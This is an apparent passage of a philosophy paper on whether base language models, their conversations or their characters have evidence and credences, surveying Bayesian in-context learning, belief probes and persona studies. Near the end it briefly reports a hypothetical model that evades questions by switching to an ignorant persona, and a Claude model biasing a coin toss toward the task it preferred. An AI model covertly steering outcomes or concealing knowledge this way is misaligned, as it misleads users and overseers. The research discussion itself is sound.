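
The expected loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and this holds only when q = p. If p is 0.7, for example, the expected loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.76 for a more confident forecast of 0.9, and 0.69 for a more cautious forecast of 0.5.

The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. If the true probabilities are p(x) and the network's forecasts are q(x), then forecasting q instead of p adds this much to the expected loss:

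Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and many natural rules don't have it. Suppose the penalty were 1 minus the probability the network gave to the actual token. With p at 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 would have only 0.30, so training with that rule would push the network toward overconfident forecasts.

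These results are about the expected loss over the distribution, but a training program can only measure the average loss over a corpus. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so a network could minimise its loss on them by memorising the token that followed each one. A network that did this everywhere would be little more than a copy of the corpus, like the hard disk that few people would credit with evidence. Developers therefore also measure the loss on text kept out of training. A low loss on that text shows that the network has learned something about the distribution, and the claim that it infers anything from its corpus depends on its having learned this.

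### One predictor and many possible authors

The mixture formula shows how a single predictor can deal with many authors. Suppose that any of several authors, or kinds of author, could have written a context c. The probability that author a wrote it and that the next token is t is P(a | c) × P(t | c, a). Only one author wrote the text, so we get the total probability of t by adding up these products:

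P(t | c) = Σₐ P(a | c) × P(t | c, a)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each author:

P(a | c) = P(a) × P(c | a) / Σ_b P(b) × P(c | b)

For example, suppose that 90% of the people who write about the shape of the Earth are scientific writers and 10% are flat-earthers. A text opens with "The truth about the Earth is that it is". Scientific writers open with this phrase with a probability of 0.02, and flat-earthers with a probability of 0.6. The predictor can then calculate:

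- scientific writer and this phrase: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- flat-earther and this phrase: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- this phrase from either: 0.018 + 0.06 = 0.078
- flat-earther, given this phrase: 0.06 / 0.078 ≈ 0.77

So a single phrase raises the probability of a flat-earther from 10% to about 77%. Now suppose that the next word is "flat" with a probability of 0.01 if the writer is scientific and 0.9 if the writer is a flat-earther. The predicted probability of "flat" is:

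0.23 × 0.01 + 0.77 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69

If "flat" does come next, the probability that the author is a flat-earther rises to over 99%, and the predictor will predict that the rest of the page defends a flat Earth. The calculation uses one set of probabilities, some of them about who is writing, so it doesn't require two subjects, one scientific and one not. A predictor that gives 77% to one kind of author and 23% to another is no more divided than a doctor who thinks a patient probably has flu but may have a cold.

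The 69% is the probability that the next word is "flat", and it need not be anyone's credence that the Earth is flat. The calculation uses how common each kind of writer is and what each kind tends to write, but it doesn't use the shape of the Earth. A geologist who was certain that the Earth is round would make the same forecast if she knew the same things about the writers. So would a predictor in a world where the Earth was flat, if everyone there had written the same words.

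Forecasts about text can also differ from estimates about the world in more ordinary cases. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, cites a finding by Paik and colleagues that text-only models' estimates of objects' colours followed how often texts mention each colour more closely than they followed human judgements. Wu points out that a model may therefore predict reports accurately while misjudging the world they describe.

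### Whether networks make this kind of inference

The mixture formula is a theorem of probability, so it holds for the distribution whatever happens inside the network. A network could give "flat" a probability of 0.69 just because "flat" followed that phrase 69% of the time in its training data. The claim that the network infers who is writing therefore needs experimental support.

The best-known version of this idea is in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). Their formula is the mixture formula with a "concept" in place of an author. A concept is a hidden feature that makes a whole document coherent, such as the tendency of short biographies to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Suppose a model gets the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was".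 On their account, the model answers "Polish" because the examples make one concept much more probable than the others, and under that concept a nationality comes next.

Real documents rarely string such sentences together, so the prompt is improbable under the pretraining distribution. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed for a certain kind of artificial text. As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become as accurate as possible, provided that each example helps distinguish the right concept from the others more than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure it. They assumed that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly.

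They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks got better at completing prompts as the prompts included more and longer examples. More examples did not help networks trained on a single concept, and the networks also failed on prompts from concepts missing from their training text. We would expect both results from a Bayesian predictor, because it has nothing to infer when it has only one hypothesis, and no evidence can lead it to a hypothesis it gives zero probability.

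Other results from the same experiments fit the account less well. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%. Two networks of different designs reached nearly the same loss on new text (1.33 and 1.35), but one completed 81% of the prompts correctly and the other 96%. So two networks may fit the distribution about equally well even though one is much better at drawing inferences from unusual contexts.

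In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside networks for signs of this kind of inference. They distinguish between learning what sort of process produces a text and working out, from the context, what state the process is now in. One of their examples is a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows this but starts watching partway through can't tell at first where the process is in its cycle. If two zeros come in a row, the first must have been the random digit, so the next digit will be 1. Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities for the three possible positions at a given moment a belief state.

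Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token of text from processes like this one. For one process, the belief states of an ideal observer form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from 64 numbers inside the network closely reproduced this fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the map had not simply forced the data into the expected shape.

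Another process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same forecast for the next token. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched the differences between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). A network that kept only what it needed for the next token would have treated states with the same forecast alike, so this network also represented information that would matter only later in the text.

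Goldstein and Levinstein think these results support the idea that language models form hypotheses about what produced the text they are given. Shai and colleagues also suggest that the users in a model's training data are like separate processes. A trained model would then have to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in, which is very close to what the reply claims about authors. But Shai and colleagues tested only processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They found the belief states in the network but did not test whether it uses them for anything like Bayesian updating. "Belief state" is also a technical term from the theory of prediction, so finding one in a network doesn't establish that the network believes anything.

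Later theorists extended the Bayesian account. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several who relaxed the assumptions of the original proof. Wu describes a study in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared small transformers' outputs with exact Bayesian answers on controlled tasks and found very close agreement.

Large language models have done worse. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the example of a drug trial in which the order of the patients doesn't matter. Suppose a model has the results for the first 50 patients. Its forecast for patient 100 should be the same as its forecast for patient 51. Making up results for the patients in between shouldn't change its forecast on average, because text the model wrote itself contains no new information about the drug. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral,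 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data and found that the models violated this requirement in some settings, particularly over long sequences. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

A defender of the reply can plausibly answer that the test assumes the model should treat the order of the data as irrelevant, as the designer of a drug trial would. But a network trained on human writing may predict that a list will drift, since the lists people write often do. Its forecasts could then be good probabilities for how a text continues, even if they are bad probabilities for how patients respond.

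*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) is harder to answer in this way. It measures how far 14 language models change their predictions after seeing inputs that break a pattern, on a scale where a full Bayesian response is 1. After three such inputs, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.43. A Bayesian predictor that gave the richer set of rules a prior probability of only 0.005 would have scored above 0.80. No stage of post-training changed the shape of the models' response, which suggests that base models already have this weakness.

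The most favourable recent results come from systems that are very unlike base models. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models to state their probabilities and found that the models generally violated Bayes' rule when given new data. Models that could reason at length and run code did far better. They could calculate exact answers in a made-up protein classification task, and could closely approximate answers to problems with no exact formula. But a model's success at writing a program to apply Bayes' rule reveals little about how the underlying network predicts the next word.

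The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Networks can infer hidden facts about a text's source from its context, and small networks can do this almost perfectly when the source is simple. Large models do this only approximately, and they respond too weakly to surprises. This is at most a minor problem for the reply, since people also only approximate Bayesian reasoning.

### Whether predicting text takes beliefs about the world

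Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a network's evidence may support conclusions about more than text, even if all its forecasts are about text. They reject Shanahan's claim that a system that only predicts words can't be sensitive to truth, comparing it to the claim that an investor who cares only about her profits has no beliefs about companies. The investor needs accurate beliefs about companies to make a profit, and keeping track of what is true could similarly help a network predict the next token. A network that has to continue "Mike Trout plays for the" will do better if it stores the fact that he plays for the Angels.

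This argument undermines the inference from "it only predicts tokens" to "it has no beliefs", but Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim it shows that models have beliefs. Accurate beliefs bring little benefit in some environments, and in some it is better to have no beliefs at all. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

A corpus by many authors offers both kinds of incentive. Representing how things fall helps a network predict a physics textbook, but for predicting a flat-earther's writing, it helps to represent what flat-earthers think, and the true shape of the Earth is of little use. Most authors agree about most everyday matters, so it may well be efficient for a network to store one picture of the world and how various authors depart from it. But it could also store only what various groups say, without marking any version as true.

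Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments show how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. They tested a method for finding beliefs in LLaMA 30b, a base model. The method trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation numbers that add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The probes met this condition easily, but they separated true sentences from false ones with only 50 to 57% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Most had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

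A better probe might still not find truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. So a probe could satisfy the condition perfectly while tracking something closer to popular opinion. This is a serious possibility for a base model, because what people commonly believe helps to predict what they write.

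Reading beliefs off a model's output is no easier. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, note that a model's output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions, so we need a principle that connects the two. If someone asks a model "Is the Earth flat?", the probability it gives to "Yes" leaves out the probability it gives to "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same. Even if we add these together, some probability goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle", so the totals for yes and no won't add up to 1. We could ignore the irrelevant tokens and rescale, but "probably" and "unsure" are relevant answers that are neither yes nor no. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, 70% for "Yes" with 12% for "probably" into one number. Rewording the question can also change all of the probabilities.

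Another common method is to sample many answers and count them, but this can be badly misleading with a base model. If we sampled the next word in the flat-earth example a hundred times, we would get "flat" about 69 times, and might conclude that the network is 69% confident that the Earth is flat. The count also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likelier tokens. If "round" were the only alternative, halving the usual temperature would raise the share of "flat" to more than 80% without changing the network. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training gives the least arbitrary reading. Even so, they find no good explanation of why the answers would reliably reveal credences, and they consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences.

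Their doubts are mainly about credences in propositions about the world. They mention that if researchers attributed to models only credences of the form "token t comes next", we could read these as shorthand for the probabilities that the model computes. This helps the reply, because the network's probabilities for tokens are definite and easy to read, so it is clear what its opinions about text would be. But if talk of those opinions is only shorthand for computed probabilities, it gives us no reason to think that the network is a subject.

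### From being trained on data to having it

The experiments on Bayesian inference test what a network does with its context, but according to the reply, the network's evidence is its corpus. In the flat-earth example, the opening phrase serves as the evidence, and the corpus has already supplied the 90%, the 0.02 and the other numbers used in the calculation. The proof by Xie and colleagues likewise starts with a model that has already fitted its training distribution. A network could therefore be excellent at inferring authors from contexts even if it never had its corpus as evidence.

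The natural answer is that earlier evidence shapes later priors. An experienced doctor expects most winter coughs to be colds because of the thousands of patients she has seen. Those patients were part of her evidence, even if she has forgotten nearly all of them. Wu makes a related point about Bayesian models that learn on several levels, where the prior for one task can reflect what the model learned from earlier data. The numbers in the flat-earth example could summarize the corpus in the same way.

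Pretraining isn't itself Bayesian updating, so this answer is weaker than it could be. An exact Bayesian learner would start with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and revise all of those probabilities with each new text. It would end up with a distribution over settings, and the order of the texts wouldn't matter if it treated them as independent samples. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, keeps just one setting and moves it a little at a time. The final setting depends on the initial weights, the order of the texts, the size of the steps and the number of passes through the corpus. As Wu says, agreement between a trained network's predictions and Bayesian ones doesn't show that its training was Bayesian conditionalisation over its weights.

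This rules out a strict version of the reply, on which the network's probabilities are exactly what its total evidence supports, but the network could still have evidence. None of the accounts of possessing evidence considered so far requires a subject to respond to its evidence perfectly. A doctor has evidence, for example, though nobody thinks her brain revises a probability for every possible arrangement of its synapses.

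A more difficult problem is that we can describe a system as if it had conditioned on data that it clearly doesn't have. Suppose a technician calibrates a kitchen scale against a hundred known weights, choosing the setting that minimises the squared errors. On standard assumptions, a Bayesian who saw the same hundred measurements would consider that setting the most probable. The scale then reads accurately because of those measurements, but they were the technician's evidence, and the scale has none. If the only reason to say that a network has its corpus as evidence is that its weights are roughly where a Bayesian learner would have put them, the same reasoning would imply that the scale has the measurements as evidence.

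Defenders of the reply can point to real differences between the network and the scale. The scale's setting affects one kind of reading. A network can combine information from millions of documents to continue a text that resembles none of them, and it can revise its forecasts as the context grows. Some experiments also suggest that models draw conclusions from their training documents that no single document states. These abilities make a network much more like the pollster than like the scale. The mixture formula can't settle whether they also make the corpus evidence that the network has, and not just the cause of its weights, because that is a question about training.

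Wu also gives a reason to doubt that the network's probabilities are credences, even if they are sensitive to the right data. A scientist can make accurate predictions with a model she believes is false. Two procedures could agree on every probability, even though one uses its conclusions in ordinary planning and the other uses them only within a simulation. The probabilities look like someone's degrees of belief only in the first case. A base model makes no plans outside the text it is predicting. So its probabilities are credences only if credences don't have to guide action towards something their subject wants, or if accurate prediction can count as a goal.

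## The case that evidence belongs to the characters or conversations, not the network

A base model may make no plans outside its text, but many characters in the text have plans and wants. The astrologer wants to keep her readers, and David wants the same job as Linda. So if only something with wants can have credences, the credences might belong to a character, or to the conversation in which the character appears. Several philosophers and AI researchers have attributed minds to characters or conversations. They write mostly about assistants, and more about beliefs than evidence, so their views need some adapting to apply to base models.

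### Conversations as subjects

Chalmers argues that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only introducing a term, so he can stay neutral about whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Congdon (2025) quotes him in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* as admitting that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment it cleans.

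Chalmers denies that the model itself has the quasi-beliefs, and Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others against the view that the network has evidence. Defenders of that view can avoid the problem of abstractness by saying they mean the network as stored and run on actual machines. The lack of change is a bigger problem, because it is hard to say that a network has learned anything from a context that doesn't change its weights. But pretraining did change the weights, so this objection shows at most that a finished network can't gain more evidence. The varied behaviour isn't a problem if the network is like the pollster. Chalmers has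 good reasons to deny that users are talking to the model, but they don't rule out a predictor whose evidence is about text.

Hardware is a poor candidate for the subject too, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. This suggests identifying the subject with a virtual instance, the model as it runs through one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the instance to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from page to page although no single machine holds it. But a service can switch models partway through a conversation, apparently without replacing whoever the user is talking to, so Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of instances that each continue the conversation from where the previous one stopped.

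A thread's evidence would presumably include the information in its context. In a base model, every new prompt would then start a new subject. If someone ran the physicist's opening a thousand times, a thousand subjects would start with the same evidence. They would diverge as the program sampled different tokens, and none could learn anything from the others.

Threads also suit assistants better than base models. An assistant writes only one side of a chat, but a base model writes every side, so if it continues a debate between the physicist and the astrologer, a single thread contains both sets of opinions. Chalmers wants the thing we talk with to have coherent apparent beliefs, and this thread doesn't. Congdon raises a similar problem for assistants: when a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once. The instruction gives no information about the world that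 could justify the reversal. Either the thread's quasi-beliefs no longer follow its evidence, or the villain is a different subject.

### What passes from token to token

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of even a single conversation are too weakly connected, since little more than a transcript links one to the next. He considers the lasting companion that users seem to meet an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier parts of a text.

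For each token it processes, the network computes and stores keys and values, which are lists of numbers. A key works like a label for the information at that point in the text, and the value carries the information itself. At a later token, the network computes queries, compares them with the earlier keys, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin call these links attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, they count 8 streams per layer from each earlier token. When the model processes token 101, it can therefore draw on

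8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 streams,

each of which carries 128 numbers.

Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and attention carried that plan forward to the end of the line. If another model had taken over after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, because one model can't use another's keys and values. It might have planned to end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models probably means switching to a different mind, so they prefer virtual instances to threads.

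If a conversation moves to a new server, the same model usually rebuilds its keys and values from the transcript, and they come out almost exactly as before. So everything the streams carry, however many there are, depends on the transcript and the weights. The streams may still make the instance one continuous subject, but they don't give it a separate source of evidence.

Much of the information an instance can use comes from the weights. It can complete "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", though the answer isn't in its context. If the instance has evidence for this, it had that evidence from the start, because of texts the network processed before the instance existed. Perhaps a subject can inherit evidence this way, but defenders of the conversation view would still have to explain how training text becomes evidence, just as defenders of the network view do.

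### Characters as subjects

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas, by which they mean stable characters a model can return to. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce a persona, wherever they are running.

Their example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe has emerged from their chats. Suppose a user loses her account, starts again with the same model and gets Aura to reappear. On the instance-persona view she has met someone new, but on the model-persona view she has found the same Aura. Oddly, the model-persona view also implies that if two users credibly tell Aura incompatible things in separate chats, one mind may come to believe both p and not-p, with no way to compare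 the evidence from the two chats. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and describe such a mind as having independent branches.

The instance-persona view also has an odd implication: if an assistant turns into Aura halfway through a chat, Aura starts with access to everything the assistant took in. Beckmann and Butlin found signs that attention also carries the persona itself forward. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had become Aura, they edited only the keys and values stored for the model's own past replies. It described itself as a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and as a "language model" all ten times after it.

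It is unclear whether base models have personas in this sense. Lu and colleagues had post-trained models play 275 roles and found that the differences in internal activity were fairly simple, with four dimensions accounting for 70% of the variation in one model. The main dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to ghosts and demons. Pushing base models towards the assistant end made them favour helpful human characters, so part of this structure exists before post-training. But the model-persona view requires distinct regions where a model tends to settle, and the evidence for those comes from post-trained models. Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish personas from roles, which they consider shallower. They say that models can play Charles Darwin but that there is no Darwin persona. Most characters in a base model's text are probably roles, and so would not be minds on either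 view.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, are more willing to attribute beliefs and desires to characters. They use Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, producing a shape called a glider that moves across the grid. The glider is a real pattern because following it is much easier than calculating every cell. Keeling and Street argue that an LLM character's beliefs and desires are real patterns too, because attributing them is the most efficient way to predict a conversation. On Dennett's view, that is enough for the character to have a mind.

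They contrast such characters with Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two people on the island tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from his personality, nothing the ball did would make their predictions converge. An LLM character responds, so two users with the same theory about it can test the theory and correct it in the same way.

Being able to predict a character's behavior from its desires isn't enough to show that it has a mind, as Keeling and Street illustrate with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Callum can predict what the Ruthless Queen will do from her desire for order at court. He can predict it equally well by thinking about Roberta, who is playing the Queen, and this still works when Roberta steps out of the role. So the only minds in the game are Callum's and Roberta's. LLM characters differ, they argue, because there is no mind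 playing them as Roberta plays the Queen. Outside the chat format, even a post-trained model shows no coherent psychology. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, and continued it as if it were a line in a computer file.

This argument conflicts with the view that the network is a predictor with evidence of its own. If it is, the network may be in Roberta's position, and its characters in the Queen's. A defender of characters could answer that knowing the network predicts text isn't enough to predict the astrologer's next sentence, and that we also have to consider what the astrologer believes. But Callum also has to consider what the Queen believes to predict Roberta's next move. If that gave the astrologer a mind, it would give the Queen one too.

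Keeling and Street also set conditions that much base-model text does not meet. A character that exists only as a possibility in the weights is a potential mind, and becomes actual only in a conversation with a user or another model. A crude character, such as one prompted by "You are a pirate", may have too little psychology to need a mind. A base model writing a diary has no conversation partner, so even a detailed diarist might not qualify.

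Marks and colleagues claim, more modestly, that attributing beliefs to the network is "fraught" but attributing them to its characters is "sensible." We can also sensibly discuss what Hamlet believes about his uncle without thinking that Hamlet exists. We can therefore use their distinction to talk about the physicist's evidence, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has that evidence.

### A doctor in 1840

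Suppose someone gives a base model the opening of a diary: "12 March 1840. A third mother on the ward has died of fever. I had come to her straight from the dissecting room, and could do nothing." The network continues the diary in the doctor's voice, and the doctor blames bad air.

The doctor's evidence consists of the three deaths, the symptoms he observed, and what he has learned from colleagues and books up to 1840. On this evidence, he might reasonably assign a 10% probability to having carried the disease on his hands. His evidence also has gaps that a real doctor's wouldn't have. A real doctor either would or wouldn't have noticed that midwives lost fewer patients. If neither the opening nor the continuation settles this, there may be no fact about whether the character noticed, just as the chatbot in the guessing game had no particular object in mind.

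The date and the few diary sentences in the context are evidence about who is writing, perhaps a doctor in 1840 or a novelist in 2015. The mention of the dissecting room slightly favours the novelist, because a modern writer would know why it matters. The doctor has no use for this evidence, since he isn't wondering whether he is in a novel. A subject whose evidence is the context is therefore more like a reader of the diary than the doctor who keeps it.

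The network has also absorbed later findings. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in Vienna wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Researchers later identified the bacteria responsible. Given these findings, it is very likely that the doctor carried the infection. The network also draws on modern histories of medicine to predict what a doctor of 1840 would think, so the character's ignorance depends partly on information he couldn't have had.

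Whether blaming bad air is reasonable depends on which of these is the subject's evidence. It may be reasonable for the doctor, but it would be unreasonable for a virtual instance that inherits everything in the weights, if the diary expressed the instance's own opinion. For a predictor of text, "bad air" is a good forecast of the diary's next words.

### Fictional evidence

One objection is that the doctor has evidence only in the story. No mother died on his ward. Williamson holds that evidence must be true, so the three deaths can't be part of anyone's evidence. The doctor might still know some general truths, such as that opium relieves pain, but his observations wouldn't count as evidence. Showing that he is a real pattern doesn't answer this objection, because a pattern in a text can make him predictable without putting him in contact with any patients.

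The objection is weaker for characters who deal with real people. If a user truthfully tells an assistant that her tree has 52 rings, the assistant receives a true report from someone who has counted them. Keeling and Street distinguish characters in live conversations from fictional characters like Frodo partly for this reason. A base model can produce both kinds, continuing a real user's conversation in one context and an invented diary in another, but only the character in the real conversation would have a plausible claim to evidence about an actual tree.

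Even then, something outside the character selects what it knows. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who has knowledge up to 2025, and Bob, who has knowledge only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest when he said he didn't know, and Alice would never have to lie. But a mechanism outside Bob would have selected him because he was ignorant.

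The 1840 doctor is in a similar position. A real doctor lacked Semmelweis's results because nobody had obtained them yet, while the character lacks them because the network, which has learned them, is predicting a text that leaves them out. One could reply that outside forces shape what everyone knows, as when a teacher decides what pupils learn. But a fact the teacher withholds isn't stored in the pupil's brain, whereas Semmelweis's results are stored in the same network that does all of the doctor's thinking.

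An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a base model could select what a character knows just by estimating what text is likely, without being a second mind. They asked a post-trained Claude model to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked. The model strongly favoured the result that led to the task it liked, while the base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%. The base model therefore showed no sign of steering the story towards an outcome of its own.

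### A test on Qwen3-32B

If a model is predicting its character, it should reproduce the character's mistakes even when it has better information. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an attempt to test this on Qwen3-32B, a post-trained assistant from Alibaba. The researchers compared the hypothesis that the network predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say with the hypothesis that the network is Qwen3 and uses all the information it has to pursue Qwen3's values.

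For each test, the researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 held a certain belief and that the belief was false. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly thinks the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase doesn't need lipoic acid. They trained the model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, but never showed it an example of Qwen3 making the mistake. Then they asked it questions under five conditions. In three, an opening instruction told it briefly that it was Qwen3, told it so at length, or asked it to play Qwen3. In the fourth, the instruction told it that it was Claude, and in the fifth there was no instruction. Another language model graded how far each answer expressed the false belief.

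Under every condition, the model learned that Qwen3 was supposed to have the false belief. It was more likely to state the falsehood when the instruction called it Qwen3, and most likely when asked to play Qwen3. In one pair of selected answers, it said as Qwen3 that the enzyme can work without lipoic acid, and as Claude that it can't. We would expect this of a predictor. But the model was much less likely to adopt harmful mistakes, such as one about how a toxic gas forms. When the documents were only in its context, it didn't adopt the false beliefs at all.

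Another experiment is closer to the case of the 1840 doctor. The researchers taught the model facts from 2025, and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If it were strictly predicting Qwen3, it would have declined to answer questions about 2025. Instead, the character usually had the information that the network had learned. The model declined 5% of the questions when told briefly that it was Qwen3, 6% with the longer description and 17% when asked to play Qwen3, compared with 2% as Claude and none without an instruction. Before it was taught the facts, it had declined 36 to 56%.

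The researchers concluded that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as being Qwen3. They noted that the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part, in which case even the modest signs of prediction could result from following that instruction. The main limitation in applying this result to base models is that post-training had already given Qwen3-32B a default character. A base model is instead trained to make the doctor as ignorant as the diary's real author would have made him.

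## Whether having evidence requires goals

The network that writes the diary may have no goals, even though the doctor in the diary wants his patients to live. If only a subject with goals can have evidence, a network without goals can't have evidence, however well it predicts.

A piece of evidence doesn't have to serve a goal. In Thomas Kelly's example, someone tells you how a film ends when you had hoped to watch it without knowing. You now have excellent evidence about the ending, and you would rather not have it. But the goals premise requires only that a subject want something, and filmgoers have many other goals. A counterexample would have to be a being that has evidence and wants nothing.

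### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson came close to describing such a being in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts and beliefs, but they can't act and aren't even disposed to. Suppose one of them has learned that dark clouds in the west usually bring rain, and it now sees dark clouds there and expects rain. It sees, believes and knows that the clouds are dark, so on nearly every account of what it takes to have evidence, this fact is part of its evidence.

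The Watchers do have desires, however. Strawson was arguing against the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this as the most widely held theory of desire. Strawson connects desire with pleasure and displeasure instead, so a Watcher can want sunshine and be pleased when it comes. The Watchers are therefore an example of having evidence without acting, but not of having evidence without goals.

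In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley extends the Weather Watchers story to "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. He thinks they could still want things in a thin sense, by setting standards for the weather and noting whether it met them. He also argues that wanting depends on believing, because wanting something to be the case requires some conception of things being the case. He suggests that believing arguably doesn't depend on wanting. If so, we can imagine Watchers who have stopped setting standards and only observe and expect. The dark clouds seem to be as much a part of their evidence as before, even though they have no goals.

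An interpretationist could deny that these Watchers believe anything, as Stalnaker's paired definitions imply. Oddly, though, a Watcher would then lose its belief that the clouds were dark when it stopped caring about rain, even if it saw and expected exactly the same things as before.

Another answer is that the Watchers have hidden dispositions, because they would act on their expectations if they had limbs and preferences, just as a paralysed person can still be disposed to act. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) defends a rule of Strawson's that blocks this answer. Under the rule, the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning it into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, since it would applaud if someone organised it into a music lover. Strawson says the pile is at most disposed to acquire a disposition.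 Milligan cites Michael Smith as a critic who considers this distinction a quibble, but it matters for base models. Someone might argue that a base model already has beliefs because it would act on them after post-training. Strawson's rule excludes that argument if post-training is what makes the model an agent.

A better answer is to count more than outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to offer it to guests (a behavioural disposition), to feel surprise if the fridge is empty (an experiential one), and to conclude that there is beer in the house (a cognitive one). A believer who cannot act is excused from the behavioural dispositions, and Schwitzgebel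 says that the Watchers still have the other two kinds. An interpretationist who accepted this could say that the Watchers have beliefs, but would have to give up the strict link between belief and action that supported the goals premise.

A base model is almost the reverse of a Watcher, because it produces output constantly but may have no experience. A goalless Watcher that also lacked experience would have only cognitive dispositions, such as a tendency to expect rain more strongly when clouds gather. Schwitzgebel's account makes no single disposition necessary for belief, so this Watcher might be an in-between case, neither clearly a believer nor clearly not one. But he developed the account for human beings, and he says that without the inner dispositions there would be no reason to regard the Watchers as believers.

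In *‘Mental’*, a chapter of the same book, Strawson defines mental beings as those capable of experience and holds that only they have mental properties. He says that he is expounding an intuition, not arguing for it. Still, many readers may think that the Watcher has evidence only because they imagine the clouds looking dark to it. The Watchers are a good reason to doubt that evidence requires goals, but a much weaker reason to think that a network without experience could have evidence.

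### Accuracy without preferences

Some theories of rational credence do not use preferences, and they support the same conclusion without relying on how anyone imagines the Watchers. A traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that if your credences break them, you will regard some bets as fair even though together they lose money whatever happens. This argument has little force for a Watcher, which never bets and has no use for money. James Joyce gave a different argument in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), and Richard Pettigrew developed it in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). Their approach, called accuracy-first epistemology, judges credences by how close they are to the truth. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood.

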